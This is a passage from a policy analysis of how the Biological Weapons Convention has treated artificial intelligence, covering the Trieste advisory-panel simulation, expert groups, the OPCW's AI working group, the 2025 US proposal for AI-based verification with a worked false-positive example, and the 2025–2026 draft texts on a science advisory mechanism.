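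That second limit may have lasted only about two years, since by August 2026 the Working Group's chair was citing reports of AI-designed viruses. The Trieste panel had itself raised the possibility that AI could help someone alter a known pathogen so it could infect a new species. According to a footnote in the InterAcademy Partnership report, synthetic biology had caused similar fears 20 years earlier, and engineers had since found it very hard to make truly new organisms that were stable.

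Participants returned several times to the step of physically making what an AI model designs, which requires a laboratory, production equipment and skilled staff. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They also worried that discussing AI could distract governments from older threats, which might offer an attacker an easier route.

### Compliance, access and disinformation

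The panel also discussed using AI to verify compliance, a subject on which India had only general questions in December 2024. States already exchange confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about their biological activities. Participants suggested that AI could review and summarise these if states put them in a shared digital space. AI might also pick out signs of secret purchases or worrying publications, but it probably could not establish intent, so someone would have to follow up. Such monitoring might intrude on privacy.

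Participants also argued that cautious, controlled access to AI tools might limit international cooperation and keep people from beneficial uses, an argument the search did not find in any national speech. One breakout discussion concluded that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and another that it could widen it. The InterAcademy Partnership report acknowledges the apparent contradiction and explains that the optimistic discussion covered only access to the tools, not the cost of running and maintaining them.

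That explanation would be useful to delegates, because Article X debates are often about whether a country may have a technology. A government could have the legal right to a protein design model but lack the computers and trained staff to use it, which an export licence would not provide.

Disinformation received more attention in Trieste than in any of the speeches or papers searched. Someone could use AI to produce research papers with false data, mislead officials during an outbreak and weaken states' trust in each other's compliance. Participants called this a "tangible challenge". The concern was practical because the treaty's members had recently spent much of a Review Conference arguing about laboratories in Ukraine.

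They also asked what a biological weapon looks like when software is involved. An inspector can recognise the parts of a bomb or missile, but AI helps people do things and is not a weapon component in the traditional sense. Combining it with ordinary research therefore makes it harder to judge the purpose of that research, which determines whether Article I prohibits it.

### Suggestions for states

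The panel "did not attempt to formulate recommendations", and participants endorsed its report only informally. They did, however, suggest some next steps:

- A primer for states parties, with definitions and examples of AI tools, what they can do with biological data, and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product.
- Continuous review of AI trends, perhaps as a standing item on a future advisory body's agenda.
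- A temporary working group on protein design and similar developments, with experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI.
- "Sandboxes", in which organisations could try out AI tools on chosen data and see how well they predict.

All of these would help states understand AI without restricting it. The panel did not propose rules for companies or limits on particular models. It noted that overregulation might harm biosecurity and that rules were unlikely to keep pace with the technology.

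In a separate, later report on procedure, the InterAcademy Partnership urged states to set clear criteria for choosing panel members, define how topics reach the panel, protect sensitive information while keeping the process open, and plan how to communicate the results. The International Science Council (2025) later convened its own expert group on the subject, which likewise stressed the need for independence and for members from many regions.

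### What the simulation can and cannot show

The Trieste meeting is good evidence that the format can work at a practical level. A mixed group of specialists discussed a difficult subject and accepted a common text within two days. Forman drafted the report overnight, and participants then revised it together. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month to draft and revise a report. They also learned that discussing AI required people from outside the life sciences, and that some participants needed help with visas.

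The exercise is weaker evidence for the hybrid model. The organisers concluded that the two bodies together are "not a political compromise" and bring real benefits, but they were assessing their own project and did not test either body alone. They also reported that the breakout groups raised many of the same issues as the November meeting, which could mean that the issues were the right ones or that a single meeting would have found them.

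A simulation without a mandate also avoids the decisions that states find hardest. The organisers chose the topic, chair and experts and consolidated the final report, all of which governments could contest in a real body. Participants had little reason to fight over wording, because no government would have to act on it. The panel could include two opposing claims about access, whereas delegates negotiating a text by consensus might delete both.

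For the same reason, its findings on AI show what the invited specialists thought in February 2024, not the position of any state. Ahabwe helped to facilitate the real talks, but he took part in Trieste as an individual.

The organisers presented their work to delegates in Geneva on 11 December 2024, in a side event at the Working Group's fifth session. InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC*, a news item about the event, mentions 26 people in the room, including some from Australia, China, India and Pakistan, and more than 50 online. AI had been the trial's test subject, but the discussion was mostly about the proposed advisory body. The three main speakers covered the body and its history, and representatives of Iran and Pakistan asked about its roles and challenges.

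### Side events and expert groups in 2025

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, held a lunchtime event focused on AI in Geneva on 13 August 2025. The event's title, *A Call to Action* (2025), refers to a statement that NTI's forum on AI and biology had issued. More than 35 experts had signed the statement, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. They expected AI to speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection, but also to increase the risk that someone would release a harmful agent, deliberately or by accident. They called on governments, companies, scientists and funders to act.

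The listed speakers were Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. NTI published the listing beforehand, so it shows only what the organisers planned, not what the speakers said or how many delegates came. NTI held another lunchtime event at a Convention meeting, called *The Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which was also due to cover the economic benefits of biotechnology.

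The August 2025 event took place over lunch on the first of the Working Group's two days on science. Delegates could have raised what they heard about AI that same afternoon, though Guthrie's account names none who did.

A second group worked mostly out of public view. INHR, a non-governmental organisation with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue on military AI among experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. In May 2024 they convened a working group on AI and biology, which met experts during 2025 at the Convention in Geneva and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai. The group produced 20 proposals, titled *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. Fifteen organisations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for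 Health Security. CNAS experts helped draft the proposals, but CNAS does not endorse such documents as an institution.

The group distinguished "general purpose" AI models, which can do many tasks, from models trained mainly on biological data. It wanted governments to require safety tests for the most worrying abilities of both. It also asked them to consider whether to limit public access to the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some models trained on sensitive biological data. It said testers should use safe substitutes if checking a model's answers in the laboratory would mean creating something dangerous, and companies that make DNA should screen orders and customers.

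These proposals are far more detailed than anything in the national statements searched, and they cover AI developers, whom the United States and India left out of their lists of measures. But governments would carry out nearly all of them at home. The only proposal that mentions the Convention is for states to consider a process for giving them scientific support on biological weapons risks from AI and other new technologies.

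A search for citations of these events by states found none, but it mainly covered the organisers' own announcements, agendas and reports. Many of these were written before the event or shortly after it, so they could not record later citations. Any such citation would most likely be in the science debates of August 2024 and August 2025.

### The chemical weapons board's working group on AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has the kind of body simulated in Trieste. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 25 members, who serve rotating terms in a personal capacity (UNIDIR, 2026). The board set up a temporary working group on AI, which held its second meeting in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group*, 2025).

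| | Trieste panel on biology | OPCW working group on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Science academies | The treaty's own scientific board |
| Its task | A question the organisers chose | Written terms of reference |
| Division of work | Two groups, each discussing the same four questions | Four subgroups, each with its own subject |
| Continuity | One online meeting and one in person | Repeated meetings, with work in between |
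| Results | A report without recommendations | Subgroups developing proposals for the OPCW |

The difference is clearest in how closely the chemists examined particular software. One subgroup looked at three publicly available programs for retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients and steps needed to make it. It found that the programs typically led users to routes already in the scientific literature. Users needed more advanced software to find a new route to a complex molecule, and an expert to judge whether it would work.

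The same subgroup explained where such software could help inspectors. If they know which chemical concerns them, it can show them routes for making it from unregulated ingredients. If they do not, programs that invent molecules produce so many candidates that ranking the threats becomes extremely difficult. Someone also has to test a new molecule in a laboratory, and the subgroup saw that step as a possible point for monitoring. The Trieste panel had recognised the same gap between digital and physical work but left the details to a future working group.

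The Shanghai meeting had a separate agenda item on language models. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind compared the main models, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, and advised members to think first and use AI afterwards. Another subgroup proposed a permanent AI unit under the board. The treaty's member states had not agreed to these experts' ideas, but the experts could report to the board.

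The Biological Weapons Convention had no such body to receive the Trieste suggestions. Nobody was responsible for writing the primer, and no board could set up the working group on protein design. A government that wanted an assessment of AI had to produce one itself or rely on academies and campaign groups, whose findings other governments could ignore. In August 2025 the Working Group's chair presented a plan for an advisory mechanism based on the chemical board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

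An advisory board for the Biological Weapons Convention would solve only part of the problem, because it would have no inspectors or designated laboratories to advise. At the OPCW, which has its own board, inspectors and designated laboratories can use advice on chemical analysis.

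## The 2025 US proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In the earlier records searched, no government had proposed using AI to check compliance. The United States had rejected the verification protocol in 2001 and was still arguing against routine inspections in 2023. US officials explained the proposal at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December but submitted no working paper on it, and it does not appear in the daily reports on the August 2026 session.

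### What Trump said and what he left open

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and said that many countries were still doing dangerous research on man-made pathogens. He presented the verification system as a response to that danger and hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

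Trump often departs from his script, so The Trench examined changes in his pace and tone in the recording. He appears to have read the pledge on the Convention from the teleprompter, which suggests that the rest of his administration had approved it and gives it some weight as policy. He improvised the surrounding remarks about the power of nuclear weapons and whether AI would turn out to be good or dangerous, so the remarks about AI should not be read as policy.

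Trump did not explain which data the system would use, who would run it, who would judge its results or whether states would have to take part. He also spoke of enforcing the Convention, but software cannot make a state comply. Verification is the separate task of establishing whether a state is complying.

NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reported that the administration planned to create the system, but neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan. The Trench repeats an unconfirmed rumour from Geneva that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., pressed for the passage late in the drafting. A late addition would explain the lack of background papers.

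A day after the speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected central international governance of AI. This didn't strictly contradict the proposal, since a treaty can use AI as a tool without controlling how countries develop it. But for everyone to trust a verification system, governments would have to agree on rules for what data it reads, how its makers test it and who may audit it. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) called for international norms on these matters in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US National Defense University. Kratsios's remarks made it less clear where the United States would negotiate such rules.

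### The proposal in Geneva

The Working Group met from 8 to 12 December 2025 and ended the session without a final report. Its chair, Meyer, discouraged general statements so that delegates would concentrate on the draft, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Delegates therefore had no obvious moment to announce a new policy or ask about one.

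Delegations submitted four working papers to the session, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), but The Trench reports that the United States did not submit one on its proposal. The US mission instead briefed several states a few days before the session. One person who attended thought the initiative would keep people busy for a couple of years but had no substance or concrete vision.

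US officials gave their fullest public explanation of the proposal on 15 December, at a side event during the Meeting of States Parties. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question and advertised a discussion of AI's potential to help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement".

Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the main speech. US officials this senior rarely come to these meetings. The Trench reports only three earlier cases in 29 years, based on memory. Those three officials addressed delegates in the formal meeting, while DiNanno spoke over lunch.

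DiNanno said AI could improve implementation and compliance and "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than Trump's. He suggested using it to help states fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early, trace the source of an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In his last paragraph, on verification itself, he asked for "new thinking" and did not mention AI.

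Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described other uses of AI, such as threat modelling and vaccine development. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people's confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

DiNanno's speech is good evidence of US policy, but little of it concerned verification. He linked AI to verification only once, as a future possibility, and The Trench connects the uses he listed with national implementation and preparedness instead. Because he spoke at a side event, the speech also did not put a proposal before the other states for decision. It is unclear how much formal business took place that day. The Trench reports that Russia blocked the agenda and that delegates met only on the first of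 three planned days. A draft report by the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records that the meeting adopted its agenda, but the draft is dated the same day, so its drafters may have written that sentence in advance.

Russia quickly called Trump's proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Russia has long wanted a binding verification treaty, so it had reason to welcome any sign that the United States was dropping its opposition, and its praise did not commit it to anything. According to The Trench, the only other responses were a few commentaries by experts.

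### A political opening or an empty one

Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought experts were wrong to focus on whether AI verification would work. Fluegel conceded that nobody expected AI to close the Convention's verification gap by itself, but thought it mattered more that an American president had spoken in favor of verification after decades of tepid statements by US officials.

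Fluegel wanted delegates at the December session to keep the White House's attention by referring to the speech, and then to offer Trump something he would like. For example, the United States could supply poorer countries with American AI tools for medical research and for preparing their declarations. This would meet its Article X obligations and promote its own technology.

The Trench argued that if the initiative were real, officials would have produced a concept note, a working paper or at least a statement explaining it. None had appeared by December, and the side event did not explain the initiative either.

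Both arguments are reasonable, but events since then favour The Trench's argument. Fluegel had warned on 4 December that the United States might abandon the idea, or take it to another forum, if nobody followed it up. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, March 2026) found that AI-based verification had not moved beyond "exploratory discussion" within the Convention.

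A search of the CBW Events daily reports on the Working Group's ninth session, which opened on 17 August 2026, found no mention of the US AI proposal. When the session opened, only Iran had submitted a working paper, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. US delegates spoke about verification that week to question the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events. Delegates were by then negotiating the last disputed phrases of a long draft, with much of the work behind closed doors, so there would have been little room for a new idea. The search did not cover the February 2026 debate, when delegates also went through the paragraphs on compliance and verification, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported.

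The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcomed Trump's 2025 speech as "timely". NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published a year and a day after the speech, described a "leadership vacuum" on AI advances, especially in relation to bioweapons.

### How AI could check compliance

New ways to verify compliance with the Convention were under discussion before Trump raised the subject. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) pointed to open-source information and microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's traits to trace its origin. Both had more to offer than when states last negotiated a protocol. Revill, who works on weapons of mass destruction at UNIDIR, also saw a gap between what was technically possible and the members' views of it.

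Since US officials had not published a design, outsiders had to supply one. The most complete is in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, which proposes "off-site" analysis, meaning that nobody visits a laboratory. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The system gathers states' yearly declarations along with public material, such as laws, budgets, purchasing notices, trade flows, patents, scientific papers and health reports.
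2. Language software turns this material into records that people can compare across countries and years. The declarations alone need a lot of work, because they arrive as scanned pages, electronic forms and free text in several languages.
3. Other software learns what is normal for a country or facility and flags departures from it. One flag might be a sudden change in purchases of the kind needed for work on highly infectious pathogens. Another might be a sharp fall in publications from a laboratory that usually publishes a lot.
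4. A human analyst looks at each flag and discards those with an innocent explanation.
5. If doubts remain, the state concerned receives a notice with the reasons and has a set time to reply in writing. Other states can then ask for consultations under Article V.

The Convention has no inspectors to take over after the fifth step. If states agreed to a visit, or if the UN Secretary-General investigated an alleged attack, AI could still analyse satellite images for planning or help distinguish an engineered outbreak from a natural one.

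The third step is the weak point. A laboratory may stop publishing because it has begun secret work, or because its best scientist has retired. Smith and colleagues note that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same from outside, and that sources such as social media and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread. Better software would find more departures from the normal pattern but would not show the intent behind them, a limit the Trieste panel had also recognised.

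Nuclear inspectors are exploring similar tools, including machine learning that identifies objects in surveillance video. They work for an agency and have a right to enter sites, so they can investigate an unusual result. The Convention has no such agency or right of entry, so a result flagged by AI would lead at most to talks between governments.

### Why most flags would be false

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent facilities, because violations are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software monitors 50,000 facilities, of which 10 are secretly working on a weapon. If it flags 90% of the violators and 1% of the innocent facilities, it will flag 9 violators and about 500 innocent facilities.

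The software catches 9 of the 10 violators, but it also flags 1% of the other 49,990 facilities, or about 500. Only about 1.8% of the 509 flagged facilities are therefore violators, even though the software has classified 99% of all facilities correctly.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are true = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here, s is the share of violators that the software flags (0.9), f is the share of innocent facilities that it flags (0.01), and p is the share of all facilities that violate the treaty (0.0002). When p is this small, f matters far more than s. Raising s to 1 would add one true flag and leave the 500 false ones.

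| Invented case | True flags | False flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of innocent facilities flagged | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% of innocent facilities flagged | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Two independent tests, each flagging 1%, and both must agree | 8 | 5 | 62% |

Much of the appeal of AI here is that it can combine sources, but the result in the last row holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and in practice they often would not. A company that builds a vaccine plant, for example, buys more equipment, hires more people and publishes less about its commercial work, all at once and for the same innocent reason.

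The first system would still be useful. It would cut the number of files to check from 50,000 to 509, and a flagged facility would be almost 90 times as likely as an average one to be a violator. If each file took two days to check, the work would keep four or five analysts busy for a year, which is about the size of the Convention's whole secretariat. But if governments treated flags as findings, they would be wrong about 98 times in 100. The National Defense University paper warns that states could use distorted evidence to accuse their rivals, and they could use the roughly 500 false flags in this way.

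Real performance could easily be worse than in the example. Developers would have few confirmed violations with which to train or test a system, so nobody could be sure that it caught 90% of them. Violators would also try to evade it. DiEuliis and colleagues point out that a state could use AI to model the monitoring system's detection threshold and then design its agents and production methods to stay below it.

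### Smaller uses and trial runs

Smith and colleagues are more interested in how AI could help governments carry out their existing duties. Laboratories now record sample withdrawals, equipment faults and door entries electronically. Software can flag unusual records for a national regulator's inspector, who may visit only occasionally. Drug manufacturers already use similar methods to spot equipment problems, though there is little public evidence from high-containment laboratories.

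Export control is a harder case because officials have to decide whether a product is on a control list, and the lists are full of conditions and exceptions. In early 2026, general-purpose language models often got this wrong when users gave them the law and a product description, sometimes clearing items that needed a licence. Tools that take the exporter through a series of questions and refer difficult cases to a person seemed more promising. South Korea's nuclear control institute uses a specialised system to do an initial sort of nuclear items, and Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that explains its export rules, with a warning that its answers may be wrong.

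AI may be able to help soonest with the yearly declarations. Of the 189 states parties, 60 submitted one every year from 2020, while 35 had never submitted any by mid-2025. Studies cited by Smith and colleagues attribute missing declarations more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. A language model could draft a declaration from government records and flag conflicts with the previous year's, and an official would then check the result. No state was known to be doing this for the Convention by March 2026.

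These uses match DiNanno's list fairly closely. They would give other states more and better information, but they are not verification, because each government would still be reporting on itself.

Several people have suggested testing the more ambitious idea on a small scale. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, Cassidy Nelson noted that earlier practice runs of verification had been physical exercises, such as mock inspections. Nelson proposed a digital one, in which states would use AI to search open sources and trade data for simulated violations. Because the organisers would have planted the violations, they could count how many the software missed and how many innocent facilities it flagged. The example above used invented figures for both. Planted violations, however, may be easier to find than ones that a government has spent years hiding.

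The Georgetown article suggests a voluntary one-year pilot using real declarations and public data. Its organisers would measure whether declarations became more complete, how many questions states asked each other because of the system's flags, and whether participants found the process fair. They could learn a lot about the burden on governments, but not how many violations the system missed, since nobody would know the true number. NTI was also pursuing a pilot to test methods of finding signs of illicit activity, and wanted it to be part of a wider plan that included better declarations and a stronger secretariat.

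The other two UNIDIR speakers addressed different problems. Geoffrey Otim wanted a common safety framework for biological design tools, with limits on access to the riskiest ones. Sana Zakaria wanted the future science advisory mechanism to publish its findings promptly, so that states could find weaknesses in their own rules and ask for help.

### Objections on trust, data and capacity

Governments are unlikely to accept an accusation from an AI system whose reasoning they cannot examine, especially if a rival built it. They might also fear that the system would be a cover for spying. Smith and colleagues add that the Convention has no body or agreed procedure for contesting an AI system's results, so introducing such a system could deepen disagreements. The usual reply is to keep people in charge. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley,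 2026) calls for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, with humans making every serious judgement. The notice and written reply in the fifth step are also meant to keep people in charge.

This reply addresses distrust of the software better than distrust of its owner. Even a clear explanation from a system that Washington controls will not reassure a state that distrusts Washington. Shared ownership would help more, but states would have to negotiate it by consensus, and consensus talks on verification have been stalled since 2001.

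In 2025, 113 states submitted declarations and 74 of them restricted access, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. That left open declarations from only 39 of the 189 parties, or about one in five. An AI system limited to public data would examine the most open countries most closely and have little information on the rest, so a government could attract less attention by publishing less. Even if its designers had no bias, such a system would not meet India's August 2026 proposal that any verification arrangement should apply equally to all states parties.

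One answer is to add a few machine-readable fields to the declaration forms that reveal nothing sensitive. Another is to use cryptographic methods that compare encrypted records without exposing their contents, as some other sectors do. States could also let the system read restricted declarations. All three options depend on governments choosing to cooperate, and a government with a secret programme would presumably leave it out of its declaration. They are therefore a fairly strong way to improve confidence among honest states, but a weak way to catch a state determined to cheat.

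Many countries lack the computers, staff and digital records to run an AI-based verification system or challenge its results. Nelson proposes counting computing power as assistance under Article X. Wealthier states would provide cloud computing and credits for secure access to AI models, which Nelson considers less risky than shipping hardware or releasing the weights of sensitive models. Smith and colleagues also want states to treat digital capacity as part of Article X cooperation. The Georgetown pilot would include small grants and translation.

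This is probably the most practical of the three replies, because it offers developing countries something they want even if verification never works. It also fits Fluegel's plan to export American AI. But a health ministry that needed US cloud credits to prepare its declaration or answer a flag would depend on a government that could withdraw them. Countries that already complain about refused export licences would probably see this as a similar risk.

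## Agreed texts and negotiating drafts

Neither the Final Document of the 2022 Review Conference nor the Working Group's draft final report of 1 October 2025 mentions artificial intelligence. The draft's closest wording is about watching "emerging and converging technologies". The draft would also set up a scientific advisory body that could discuss AI, but a single government could block it from starting a dedicated study. States had still not agreed on a final report when the Working Group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026.

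| Text | Standing | Names AI? | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme for 2018–2020 (December 2017) | Agreed | No | Genome editing; "any other science and technology developments" |
| Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference (December 2022) | Agreed | No | "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" (paragraphs 8, 17 and 19) |
| Reports of the Meetings of States Parties, 2018–2025 | Agreed, some purely procedural | Outside the search | Not known |
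| Elements paper (May 2025) and rolling text (August 2025) | Chair's drafts | Outside the search | Some rolling-text paragraphs named specific technologies |
| Draft final report (1 October 2025) | Chair's draft | No | "emerging and converging technologies" (Annex I, paragraphs 10 and 13) |
| Later drafts (December 2025 to August 2026) | Chair's drafts, accepted in part | Outside the search | Not known |

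### The agreed texts of 2017 and 2022

States agreed a programme in 2017 that named one technology, genome editing, and scheduled it for one year. Because it was named, genome editing took up much of a day in 2018, while AI received one sentence in the chair's summary in 2019.

In 2022 states named no technology at all. Paragraph 8 of the Final Document, the Working Group's mandate, lists seven subjects, the second of which is measures on "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The BWC Review Conference used the same phrase in paragraph 17, on what the next Review Conference should examine, and in paragraph 19, on a mechanism to review science and advise states. Paragraph 18 calls for a parallel mechanism on cooperation under Article X. (Guthrie's daily reports give these last two numbers the other way round.)

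In 2022, states decided only "to develop with a view to establishing" each of the two mechanisms, and asked the Working Group for recommendations. Under paragraph 8, the group should design its measures to support cooperation, research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". That condition would matter for any proposal about AI. A government that wanted to restrict protein design models, for example, would have to explain how the restriction met it.

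This document does not mention AI, but that is weak evidence of what states thought, because the document lacks the article-by-article review that Russia blocked. A committee had held 11 meetings on that review and compiled every proposal that delegations made. The compilation and the rejected draft declaration are the best places to check whether anyone proposed a sentence on AI in 2022, but the search did not cover them.

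It also did not cover the full reports of the annual Meetings of States Parties from 2018 to 2025. The reports for 2023 and 2024 are unlikely to mention AI. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Russia's objection to the way observers might take part kept states from adopting rules of procedure, so those meetings did little beyond scheduling the next year's work. A draft report by the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) lists the dates of three meetings for 2025, followed immediately by documentation.

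### The drafts of 2025

The Working Group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, set out the group's results in a paper of elements in May 2025, the rolling text in August, a draft final report on 1 October and a new version on 1 December. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that the rolling text drew on work by the facilitators for each subject, and that Meyer recast it because anything the group agreed would have to be a formal decision.

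The search covered the October draft in full but none of the other versions, so the versions cannot be compared line by line. According to the daily reports, delegates asked for "technology-agnostic" wording in August. The October draft's measures on science name no technology, so those delegates seem to have got the wording they wanted within about six weeks. AI may have been among the technologies removed, but only the rolling text could confirm this.

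Five paragraphs in the October draft, by the BWC Working Group, could apply to AI:

- **Paragraph 10** encourages states to keep watching "emerging and converging technologies" for both risks and opportunities, and to share what they learn in working papers and presentations.
- **Paragraph 11** encourages them to share their thinking on scientific advances, including how these affect compliance and verification.
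- **Paragraph 12** encourages the voluntary use of foresight methods to give early warning of technologies that someone could misuse.
- **Paragraph 13** concerns national measures against the deliberate misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies".
- **Paragraph 24(c)** would have a new working group on verification consider whether scientific advances make proposed measures less effective or new ones possible.

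None of them has a framing label, because the draft does not name the converging fields. The only computing it describes is administrative, such as databases, a web portal and an electronic platform for the yearly declarations.

Paragraphs 10 to 12 only encourage states to act. Paragraph 13 is somewhat stronger because it presupposes that governments will develop "necessary measures", but they can decide what is necessary in their own circumstances. A country could cite this paragraph to support requiring safety tests for biological design tools, but one that did nothing about them could probably still say that it had considered the matter.

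Paragraph 24(c) would let states discuss the US idea of AI-based verification in the new group, which would study "off-site" methods as well as inspections. Under paragraph 26, states could volunteer for practice runs and report the results. Supporters of AI-based monitoring would therefore not need a separate mandate. The group would report by consensus to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in about 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner.

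### Neglect or general wording

The evidence suggests that governments left AI out of the October draft because they wanted wording broad enough to cover any technology, not because they neglected the subject. The draft's science measures do not mention gene editing or DNA synthesis either, although delegates had discussed both since 2018. Delegates also knew about AI, which had come up often in the August 2023 debate.

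The treaty itself works the same way, since its ban depends on purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this "general purpose criterion" extends the ban to undiscovered pathogens. Adding "artificial intelligence" to a list would not strengthen the ban, and might encourage a future government to argue that unlisted technologies were exempt.

There may also have been a tactical reason to leave AI out. The only scientific initiative the October draft names is the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct, which are voluntary. That draft had states "welcome" them. By August 2026 the verb under discussion was "acknowledge". China, which had started from "endorse", said this was as far as it would go. Iran preferred "take note" and the United States wanted to delete the sentence, as CBW Events reported. Given this disagreement over a voluntary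 code, a sentence on AI would probably have been at least as hard to agree on.

General wording has a drawback, however, because someone must still decide to study a new technology even if a ban covers it automatically. Genome editing got so much attention in 2018 partly because officials knew months ahead that it would be on the agenda. Paragraph 10 would have every state monitor all relevant technologies without making any state responsible for reporting on AI.

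In the UNIDIR commentary *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover the full range of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. The October wording is broad enough to cover this range, but whether it would do so in practice depends mostly on the proposed science advisory mechanism.

### The proposed science advisory mechanism

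Annex III of the October draft describes a mechanism with two permanent bodies and the option of temporary groups. The mechanism would give advice but have no power to decide policy.

The larger body, the Review Group, would be open to one expert from each state party. It would meet for four days a year, make a first assessment of the topics it received, and send a broad review to the smaller body, the Reporting Committee. The committee would have up to 25 members, the same number as the chemical weapons board. It would hold two three-day meetings a year, study the same topics, and report findings and recommendations to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Together the two bodies would meet for ten days a year, compared with two for the old expert meetings on science.

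Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve in a personal capacity. The draft names research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies" and military organisations as sources of committee members. A university computer scientist could qualify, but the list does not include AI companies, where many of the people who build the most capable models work. They could more easily join a temporary working group, which may have up to 15 members from inside or outside the mechanism. Its chair may also invite further specialists from industry. Members of all these bodies must be citizens of states parties, so an Israeli scientist, for example, could not serve.

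The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommended an independent, science-based body that could bring in extra expertise. The October draft partly meets this recommendation. Members would have to declare conflicts of interest, and the regular budget would pay for committee members to attend, which addresses a concern delegates raised in August. But the experts would meet in closed session, and the secretariat "may" post their findings online but would not have to, so outside specialists might never be able to check the mechanism's conclusions about AI.

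Both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". The experts would have to agree that a report described their disagreement fairly, but would not have to settle it. For example, they could record that some members thought AI design tools would soon help an unskilled attacker while others thought laboratory work would remain the main obstacle. The Trieste panel had done much the same when it kept two opposing claims about access.

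In February 2026 some delegations still wanted consensus reports, though many of them accepted this approach. Others, including Meyer, stressed that scientific judgements differ from political ones. Guthrie thought that many speakers had no direct experience of scientific advice and imagined it as a simple sequence in which officials ask a question, experts answer and officials act. In practice, he wrote, how officials frame the question strongly influences the answer. A committee asked whether AI makes biological attacks easier would write a very different report from one asked how AI could help poorer countries detect outbreaks.

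### Whether it could take up AI unprompted

The October draft would let the experts raise AI on their own initiative, but would give them only limited power to act on it.

| Way to take up AI | Who would decide | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A broad theme for the coming years | Review Conference or special conference, by consensus | One objection |
| A specific topic within that theme | Annual Meeting of States Parties; the experts may propose topics | One objection, or a meeting stuck on procedure |
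| A temporary working group | States, by written silence procedure, on the chair's proposal | One objection, or lack of money |
| The broad study for each Review Conference | The experts themselves | Disagreement among the experts |

The experts would have the most freedom under the text in the last row. Before each Review Conference, the mechanism would prepare a general study of what new science means for the Convention, and the study could cover AI without a government assigning it as a topic. The experts would also have a standing duty to monitor relevant developments, and any member could add an item to a meeting's agenda if it fell within the mandate.

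Anything more focused would depend on governments. Under a silence procedure, a proposal goes ahead unless a state objects by a deadline, so one government could block a working group on protein design without giving a public reason. Assigning AI as an annual topic would be even harder if the Meeting of States Parties could not agree on its own agenda, as happened in 2023 and 2024.

Suppose researchers published a much better method for designing viruses with AI six months after a Review Conference, and no existing theme covered it. If states waited for the next Review Conference to choose a new theme, work would not start for four and a half years, whereas a temporary working group could start within months if nobody objected. Delegates provisionally agreed in February 2026 that members should get 60 days' notice of a new group's first meeting but could accept less in urgent cases.

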